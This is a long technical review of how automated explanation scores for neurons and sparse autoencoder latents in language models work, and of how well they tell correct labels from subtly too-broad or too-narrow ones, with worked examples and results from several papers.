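# Testing Automated Explanation Scores on Features Whose Meaning Is Known

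## What is an explanation score, and why test it on features whose meaning is known?

An explanation score measures how well a short description in words predicts the behaviour of one small part of a neural network. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models rely on these scores because there are millions of parts, too many for people to read through. A language model writes a description of each part, then a model, often the same one, uses the description to predict the part's behaviour on new text, and those predictions are scored for accuracy. Researchers use the scores to decide which descriptions to keep and which methods of dividing a network into parts work best. These uses assume that a correct description scores higher than a wrong one, even a wrong one that is nearly correct.

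### Units, features and labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given token. For example, a neuron might output zero on almost every word and a large number on the names of months. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number, which includes combinations of neurons. A feature is the property of the input that a unit responds to, such as being the name of a month.

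Single neurons turn out to be awkward things to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. They suspect that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that any one neuron takes part in many unrelated jobs. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the same suspicion and look for the combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer on one token, their autoencoder computes

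$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $f_i$ is a row of the matrix $M$ and stands for one direction in the space of activations, and $c_i$ is the amount of that direction present on the token. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalises a poor copy of $x$. The other term, a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the $c_i$, penalises a copy that uses many dictionary items at once. Each item is called a latent, and it counts as a unit, as a neuron does, because $c_i$ is a single number per token.

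Training produces only the directions. Nothing in $M$ marks a latent as representing months or legal language, so somebody has to look at texts on which the latent is active and propose a label, a description in ordinary words. Papers also call the label an explanation, a description or an interpretation, and many use "feature" for the latent itself. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for a single layer. At that scale, the explainer that writes the label and the scorer that tests it are in practice both language models.

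### How a label gets its score

Most later work follows a procedure from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, published in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe how it used two models. The neurons studied were in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, a far larger model, wrote a label for each neuron from texts that activated it strongly. Given only the label and some further text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations.

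Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to latents. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the latent's activation on every token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with those activations, asked it when the latent fires, and used its answer as the label. GPT-3.5 then received the label and ten other fragments, five highly activating and five drawn at random, and predicted the activation on each token, a task called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations and the true ones.

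Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the correlation out for tokens pooled over all the texts. With $a_{st}$ for the true activation of token $t$ in text $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ for the simulated one, and a bar for the average over all tokens,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

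A perfect match gives 1, and simulated values with no linear relation to the true ones give 0. Multiplying all the simulated values by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change $r$, so the score measures how well the pattern of high and low values matches, regardless of scale.

Suppose a latent has the label "names of months", and the scorer has three short texts. The numbers are made up.

| Text | True activations | Simulated activations |
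|---|---|---|
| We met in June | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 9 |
| By April it rained | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 0, 0 |
| The dog may bark | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

The simulator missed the difference in strength between June and April and wrongly predicted some activation on the verb "may", but the correlation over the twelve tokens is still 0.96. If the label were instead "names of months in the first half of the year", a good simulator would return the same twelve numbers, and the score would again be 0.96, because the sample contains no later months such as October. At most one of the two labels can be right, and we can't tell which from the score.

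Real scores are much lower than that. Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. A label about the number 5, with some weaker activity on names and nouns, scored 0.57, and one about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. The other three labels were "parts of individual names, especially last names" (0.33), "legal terms and court case references" (0.19), and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11).

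The mixture of strong and random texts, known as top-and-random sampling, is used because a random sample of ten 64-token fragments will contain no strong activation for most latents. Cunningham and colleagues grant that random text alone would be the truer test if one could use enough of it. When they scored only random fragments, the scores dropped, although latents still beat the alternatives used for comparison, such as random directions. Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding measure. As Atkinson and Feucht explain it, one replaces the real activations in the network with the simulated ones, then compares the change in the network's predictions with the change from substituting the neuron's average. This takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

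### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive, since the scorer has to produce a number for every token. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, proposed two cheaper tasks, which Paulo and colleagues then developed. Paulo and colleagues estimate that either task costs at most a fifth as much as simulation. They also argue that because a latent is inactive on nearly every token, most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is on or off. In their view, a label should therefore work as a yes-or-no classifier, and asking for exact strengths adds little.

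In detection, the scorer is given the label and some whole texts, and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each text. EleutherAI sorted a latent's activating texts into ten groups by activation strength, drew five from each group, and added 20 random texts on which the latent was inactive. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI used 70 activating texts per latent. In 50 of them, the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the other 20, roughly the usual number of tokens were marked, but these tokens did not activate the latent. Later implementations differ in the details. For example, the fuzzing runs that Chen examined take their negative items from texts on which the latent is entirely inactive.

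The usual summary of either task is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{positive item}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{negative item}]\big)$$

Suppose the months latent is active in 10 of 50 texts. The scorer answers yes for nine of those 10, and also for eight of the 40 texts where the latent is inactive, perhaps ones containing "may" or "march". It is right on 90 per cent of the active texts and 80 per cent of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. A scorer that always answered no would be right on 80 per cent of all the texts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

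The two tasks are sensitive to different mistakes. Detection does not penalize a label that picks out the right sort of text but is wrong about which token matters. Fuzzing may not penalize a label that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need, so Paulo and colleagues advise using both.

### What a high score leaves open

The latent labelled as responding to legal terms may have scored 0.19 because the label is wrong, because GPT-3.5 applied a correct label poorly, or because the latent responds to a jumble that no short label fits. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to label-based scores because one number mixes up the writing of the label, the judging of it, and how interpretable the latent was to begin with. They instead drop the label, show a person or a model four texts that activate a latent and one that does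 not, and ask for the odd one out. People answered correctly 65 per cent of the time over 56 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is a fair way to test whether a latent has a recognisable pattern, but it does not test whether a given label states that pattern correctly.

A high score suggests that all three things went well, but the evidence for this is circular. Nobody knows the true meaning of an ordinary latent, so the main reason to believe its label is the score, and the main reason to trust the score is that high-scoring labels look believable. In its own summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL received labels, written by GPT-4, that scored at least 0.8. It is careful to say that these labels account for most of what strongly activates the neurons "according to GPT‑4".

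When one model both writes and scores labels, the same weakness may affect both steps. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes failed to find patterns that depend on the next or previous token. An explainer with that weakness will miss the right label, and a scorer with the same weakness may fail to reward it when someone else supplies it. Bills and colleagues also considered whether GPT-4 might write labels that help GPT-4 predict activations in a way no human reader could follow, and they found that people do prefer the higher-scoring labels. That result is reassuring about such hidden codes, but less so about the more common case of a label that is slightly wrong and still reads well to a person.

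Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the neuron labels that had scored 0.8 or above. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things that each label covers, and they searched a large corpus for other strings that activated the neuron. The neuron was active on 64 per cent of what its label covered, and the label covered 50 per cent of what activated the neuron. These figures look somewhat worse than they are because the test counted any activation above zero, however faint. Results on the new test also hardly correlated with the original scores (−0.1), but those scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow for much correlation to appear. Still, half of a neuron's activity is a lot for a label to miss when its score is near the top of the scale. The original score used only ten excerpts per neuron,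 too few to give much chance of revealing a label's errors.

Explanation scores are usually checked against human judgment. Paulo and Belrose call it the gold standard, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the scores agree fairly well with human opinion. But the raters compared labels with sample texts, much as the scorer does, and they also had no answer key giving each feature's true meaning.

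Part of a score may have nothing to do with the label. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels, and wrote a rule that only counts the marked tokens, ignoring the label and the text. The code that builds the items happens to put more marks on the negative ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Given which count to look for, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen found no sign that the language models were using this cue, and did not show that published rankings are wrong. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can do better on the same items.

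The scores are still useful for detecting a label that belongs to another latent. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random, the labels predicted nothing. On ordinary stretches of text that Chen cut to remove such cues, a simulator's average correlation was 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. But shuffled labels are easy to reject, and an explainer that has just read 20 or 40 activating texts will seldom produce a label that far off. Its mistakes are more likely to be smaller, such as "names of months in the first half of the year".

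### Asking whether the right label wins

A score can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. The 0.96 for both month labels would be the same on every repetition with those three texts, so it is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't help in choosing between the labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) explicitly addresses reliability. It finds that the choice of text corpus, sampling method, explainer and prompt wording together account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder does. That is a serious problem for anyone comparing scores across papers, but fixing it would only make the scores more consistent. It would not show that a higher score means a more accurate label.

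To show it, one needs units whose correct label is settled before any scoring begins. The test then has a simple form. Take a known feature, the activations $a$ of its unit, the correct label $t^{*}$, and a set $W$ of wrong labels, some of them only a little too broad or too narrow. The score $s$ passes on that feature if

$$s(a, t^{*}) > s(a, t) \quad \text{for every } t \in W$$

Oikarinen and colleagues state the same requirement in words. The correct description should score highest, above descriptions that are too specific or too general, and a tie counts as a failure.

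Ranking labels by score has some advantages over asking whether a single score is high. Nobody has to decide what score counts as good. The researcher supplies the labels, so the explainer cannot be the cause of a bad result. And because the scorer tests every label on the same texts, a cue of the kind Chen found cannot favour the correct one. A scorer that relied only on the number of marks would give every label the same score and fail. One win can be luck, so the test needs many features, and its result is the share of them on which the correct label scores highest.

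Researchers can know a unit's meaning by construction, when they write the function it computes, as Bills and colleagues did on a small scale with artificial "neuron puzzles". They can know it by training target, when the unit was trained to detect a named concept and learned it well enough for the concept's name to serve as the label. Or they can know it by independent check, when a program or a set of annotations shows for every token whether the feature is present. Bricken and colleagues did this when they compared a latent for Arabic script with the Unicode ranges of the characters.

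## How can a test tell whether a score rejects subtly wrong labels?

Whether the correct label scores highest depends on the wrong labels it is compared with, the scoring formula, and the inputs used to compute the score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the formulas alone, using the data instead of a language model to determine which inputs each label applies to. They found that several common formulas, including balanced accuracy, give nearly the same score when a label for a rare feature covers twice as many inputs as it should.

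### How a label can be slightly wrong

Most subtly wrong labels have the wrong scope. A label is too broad if it covers inputs on which the unit is inactive, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs on which the unit is active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose label on Neuronpedia is about web development instructions. Texts that a model wrote to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responds to code in the Dart programming language. The label "black cat" would be too narrow for a unit that responds to all cats.

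Some labels are too narrow because they give only one of a feature's several meanings. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose published label lists names such as "Bryson" and "Bryony". The neuron responds to similar names, but also to the word "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code.

Other labels have the right words but miss the context. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and no text in that dataset could expose the mistake. Puri and colleagues found a real case, in which a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt".

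A label may also name something that merely tends to occur alongside the feature. In a LessWrong post about a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a latent that responds to nouns related to television. It was automatically labelled as responding to the preposition "on", presumably because of phrases like "on television". This label is too broad, because most uses of "on" have nothing to do with television, and also too narrow, because it leaves out the nouns. Huang and colleagues' table of errors includes a similar mixture for a neuron labelled "days of the week", which was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

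Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures are labels that cover too much or too little. These errors are easy to imitate by adding inputs to the set a label covers or removing them from it. But this method leaves out errors about how strongly inputs activate a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) built 80 synthetic features, each with a correct label that states which inputs activate it strongly and which moderately. The wrong label swapped the two and changed nothing else, so both labels covered the same inputs and called for the same yes-or-no answers. As expected, scoring rules based on such answers, including a version of fuzzing, scored the correct label strictly higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A rule that used coarse levels of activation did so for 67, and the paper's own rule, DAME, did so for all 80.

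### How common these errors are

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels by hand for the first 50 latents of one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. They judged that 19 of the 50, or 38 per cent, failed at least one of their criteria:

| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes inputs, although the latent is really about the model's next word | 7 |
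| Unclear or far too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The 38 per cent figure overstates the problem here, because some of these labels may describe the latent's inputs accurately. One of the three unclear labels was 89 words long, while a person gave the same description in 14. About nine of the 50 labels, or 18 per cent, are wrong about which inputs activate the latent. The sample is small, so the true rate for that autoencoder could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.

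*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* found more errors in an informal check that used a stricter standard. Language models turned some of the labels into regular expressions, search patterns that a program can apply exactly. About half of these labels matched their latents almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check only works for labels about particular strings, which ought to be the easier ones to get right.

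Sometimes a label is too broad partly because of the latent it describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a model read 15 texts that activate a latent and write ten similar ones, without using any label, then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. When people compared some of the new texts with the originals, they rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable, against 83 per cent of those that had activated it. So for these latents, almost any label a person would think of is too broad. One known cause is absorption, where a latent for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

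Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the figure was only 6 per cent (82 out of 1,347). The true figure may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to drop about four fifths of the latents they sampled. Some were too rare, and others often stopped responding when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. The second group probably includes many that depend on context.

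Human labels have similar gaps. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", appeared 101 times. Much of this repetition is harmless, because the latents come from two models and many layers, and each layer could have its own latent for plural nouns. But the experts had added notes to some of these labels, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", so they evidently knew about a condition that the label didn't mention.

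### Comparing a label with a unit

To score a label as a set, one asks of every input whether the unit is active and whether the label applies. There are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an input where both hold, and a true negative (TN) one where neither does. If the label applies but the unit is inactive, the input is a false positive (FP), and if the unit is active but the label doesn't apply, it is a false negative (FN). Then

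$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of the unit's activity that the label covers, and precision is the share of the label's inputs that activate the unit. Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. F1 and IoU always rank labels the same way, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

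AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher value from the label than a randomly chosen inactive one, with a tie counting as half. For a label that only gives yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy. Correlation uses the same formula as for simulation, but replaces the simulated activation with the label's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "pets" neuron. The dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The paper gives recall, precision and IoU for four labels, and the other columns follow from the same counts.

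| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Balanced accuracy, AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The usual human check, in which people look at a unit's strongest inputs and say whether the label fits them, measures only recall, so it can't show that "animal" is too broad. The other measures all score "pet" highest. ("Animal" has no correlation because it is true of every picture and so never varies.) Balanced accuracy seems to work well here, but half of these pictures activate the neuron, and real features activate much more rarely.

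### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that need no knowledge of what a concept means. They start with a unit $k$ and its correct concept, as a list $c$ with a 1 for each input that has the concept and a 0 for each that doesn't. The Missing Labels test imitates a label that is too narrow. It changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which removes about half the positives. The Extra Labels test imitates a label that is too broad. It leaves every 1 alone and changes each 0 to 1 with probability

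$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert_1}{n-\lVert c\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the number of positives and $n$ the number of inputs. On average this doubles the positives. Both tests then compare the new score with the old one:

$$\Delta s(k) = s(a_k, c^{\pm}) - s(a_k, c)$$

Here $a_k$ is the list of the unit's activations and $c^{\pm}$ is the altered list. The researchers rescale every metric from 0 to 1 and count a unit as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if more than 90 per cent of units are successes.

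They ran the tests in eight settings, on units from image classifiers, bird-recognition models, and GPT-2. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept exactly, at frequencies from about one input in two down to one in 10,000. These are the average success rates on the real units for 12 of the 18 metrics:

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
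| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the top five of the 18 scores pass. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. The researchers advise against relying on cosine similarity even though it passes. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of concept units, which makes no real difference to what the units detect, cosine similarity almost completely lost its ability to match units with concepts.

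The averages also hide a weakness in F1 and IoU. On the output units of a classifier trained to recognise places, these scores fell for only 57 per cent of units in the Missing Labels test, while correlation fell for 99 per cent. Both F1 and IoU need a cut-off above which a unit counts as active, and no single cut-off suits every unit.

### Why rare features cause most of the failures

For an ideal unit that is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, Oikarinen and colleagues worked out exactly how much each score falls when the positives double:

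| Metric | Fall in score | At $\gamma = 0.1$ | At $\gamma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | $1/3$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ | 0.056 | 0.0005 |
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy divides the false positives by the number of inactive inputs. If the feature is rare, that number is very large, so even a label that is wrong half the time it applies has few false positives in comparison. F1 and IoU don't count true negatives, so their number doesn't affect either score.

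The same pattern appears in real units. In one of the bird models, where every concept was present in at least 5 per cent of the images, balanced accuracy fell as it should for all units. In the smallest GPT-2, where each output unit predicts one particular token, it fell as it should for only 10 per cent of the output units.

Balanced accuracy still ranks the correct label first for an ideal unit, by 0.0005 if the feature occurs once in a thousand inputs. It fails the test because the score must fall by more than 0.001 when the label is wrong. When the researchers lowered this threshold to 0.0001 on one image classifier, balanced accuracy's success rate rose from 23 to nearly 100 per cent. They argue that it would still fail at any threshold if the feature were rare enough, whereas F1 falls by a third however rare the feature is. A stronger reason for a threshold, it seems to me, is that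 the errors of any real scorer would hide such a small lead.

### Random extras and real superclasses

No explainer writes a label that covers the right inputs plus a random selection of others, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated both tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They replaced the random extras with the smallest category that contains the correct one, and the random half with the largest category inside the correct one.

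The researchers call the results essentially identical. This is right about which metrics pass, but in the Extra Labels test some of the failing ones did noticeably better with real categories. Balanced accuracy rose from 0 to 65 per cent, AUC from 17 to 52, and correlation with top-and-random sampling from 47 to 70. Recall stayed at 0, and F1 and correlation on the full data stayed above 99. The gains probably occurred because a real category often more than doubles the number of positives, which makes the error easier to see. In a separate check, balanced accuracy reached 64 per cent when the researchers tripled the positives at random, compared with 24 per cent when they doubled them.

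Both versions take the label's answers from the dataset, so they assume that the scorer applies every label perfectly. Real scorers make mistakes, which can lower the more careful label's score. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a latent that a person described as responding to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Passing both tests is therefore necessary for a good score, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, but not sufficient.

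### A rare feature worked through

Suppose a unit is active on 100 inputs out of 100,000, which is as often as a single category appears in ImageNet. One wrong label covers those 100 inputs and 100 others, while another covers only 50 of the 100.

| Metric | Correct label | Too broad (200 inputs) | Too narrow (50 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
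| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad label's 100 false positives are spread over 99,900 inactive inputs, so it is right about 99.9 per cent of them. It is also right about all the active inputs, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.9995. If a scorer had the correct label but misjudged a single active input, balanced accuracy would drop to 0.995. That one mistake would lower the score ten times as much as a label that is wrong half the time it applies.

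Correlation handles both errors well, as long as it uses all 100,000 inputs. But it would be expensive to have a language model judge that many for each label, which is why researchers use top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the most strongly activating ones and 25 at random. With the unit above, all 25 of the top inputs are active, and both the correct label and the broad one cover them. Only the random inputs can separate the two labels, and each has a chance of one in 1,000 of being one of the 100 extras. The chance that none of them is comes to

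$$(1 - 0.001)^{25} \approx 0.975$$

In 97.5 per cent of draws, the two labels give the same answer on all 50 inputs, so any formula gives them the same score. In the other draws, the labels usually differ on just one input, and the broad label still gets a correlation of about 0.96.

The same calculation closely matches what Oikarinen and colleagues found when they simulated the Extra Labels test with this kind of sampling:

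| Frequency of the feature | Chance of drawing an extra input | Simulated runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.01 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues had made the same point with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the label "2000 and 2001". With five random texts, the chance of seeing "2001" is only about five times its frequency in the corpus, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score. Adding more random texts helps slowly: for the unit above, a test would need about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including even one of the extra inputs.

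The narrow label has no such luck. If the 25 top inputs are a random selection from the 100 active ones, about half of them will fall outside the label. The chance that all 25 fall inside it is

$$\binom{50}{25} \Big/ \binom{100}{25} \approx 5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one in two billion. On a typical draw, the label misses 12 or 13 of the active inputs, and its correlation is about 0.58.

This depends on which half the label leaves out. A narrow label that covers the 50 strongest inputs also gets a perfect score if the sample consists of the 25 strongest. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the strongest activations often suggest a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98 per cent of the total, look different and much noisier. Drawing active texts from every level of strength, as EleutherAI does for detection, largely solves this problem. It doesn't help with broad labels, because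 a sample of 20 random inactive texts has only a 2 per cent chance of including one of the extra inputs that a broad label covers.

### Drawing inputs from the label

The sample in the worked example misses the broad label's mistakes because it was chosen by the unit's activity, and the mistakes are inputs that leave the unit inactive. A test can catch them by also drawing some inputs from those the label covers. If one picks 25 of the broad label's 200 inputs at random, the chance that all of them activate the unit is less than one in 30 million. Huang and colleagues used this approach in their retest, measuring precision on the sentences written for each label and recall on the strings from the corpus.

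Oikarinen and colleagues point out that evaluations whose only positives are generated text usually treat all ordinary text as negative, although some of it will contain the concept. The metrics that tolerate this error fail the Missing Labels test, so they favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, as Huang and colleagues did.

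Another approach is to oversample the useful inputs and then correct for the oversampling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) draw an image more often if the neuron's activation is high and a model that takes little compute predicts that the label applies. They then weight each image to offset its chance of selection, so the result estimates the correlation over the whole dataset. On image models, this method needed about one-thirtieth as many human judgements as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

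This sampling method may not be enough to reject a label that is too broad. In the worked example, if the cheap model always applies the label correctly, the formula takes more than 99 per cent of its draws from the 100 active inputs and only about 0.1 per cent from the 100 extras. A sample of 300 would contain none of the extras about three times in four, and the correction can't make up for inputs that were never sampled.

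Researchers can also look for inactive inputs that resemble active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 random inactive texts, and separately on up to 50 inactive texts where a latent with a similar direction fires. McCann proposes comparing texts that activate one latent but not its neighbour with texts that do the opposite, and counting how often the label leads a model to prefer the right text. A label that fits both latents equally well, such as "plural nouns", would score about 0.5. McCann did not run this test, but estimates it would cost roughly 32 times as much as ordinary detection.

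When a feature's meaning is known, the tester has both the correct label and the wrong one, and can choose inputs on which they disagree. The score is most likely to pick the correct label on these inputs. Success on them is weak evidence of how well the score ordinarily works, because random sampling would seldom include them.

### What FADE's separate measures add

A single number doesn't show in which direction a label is wrong. Puri and colleagues designed FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation) to give four numbers instead.

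Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes texts to fit the label, and FADE compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation on a text written for the label, and $a_n$ is the activation on an ordinary text. The result is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they overlap as if drawn at random from the same distribution. The absolute value allows for neurons that signal a concept by low activation.

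Responsiveness and purity use natural text. A model rates whether each of about 500 texts contains the concept clearly, partly, or not at all, and FADE discards the partial cases. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining two groups. Purity is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation, so it is higher when fewer texts without the concept appear near the top.

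The latent labelled "belt" had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Sentences about belts don't activate it, but the natural texts that do activate it all contain the word. Another latent, with a label about the token "self" in object-oriented code, had a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81 but low clarity, and it ignores many uses of "self". Both labels are too broad, and clarity reveals this because it is the only one of the three measures that takes its texts from the label. The natural texts have the same weakness as top-and-random sampling. FADE takes 50 from the strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges, and in the worked example those 450 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 100 extra inputs.

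By contrast, the neuron labelled with names like "Bryson" had good clarity and responsiveness, because such names do activate it, but its purity was close to zero because many other things do too. Its simulation score was 0.77. Among the Llama neurons that Puri and colleagues sampled, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity.

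They also compared Neuronpedia's labels for two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer:

| Autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000 latents | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity falls much more than the other two. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label that would have worked for the smaller one no longer activates the right latent. That fits with broad labels being the main problem, but low clarity can have other causes, such as a model that writes poor examples or a latent that responds to only some of the texts it should. Nobody knew the true meanings of these latents, so FADE's diagnoses depend on a language model's judgement and the researchers' inspection.

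The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the output. FADE multiplies the unit's activation by factors from −50 to 50, lets the model continue some text, and has another model judge how many of the continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the unit switched off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

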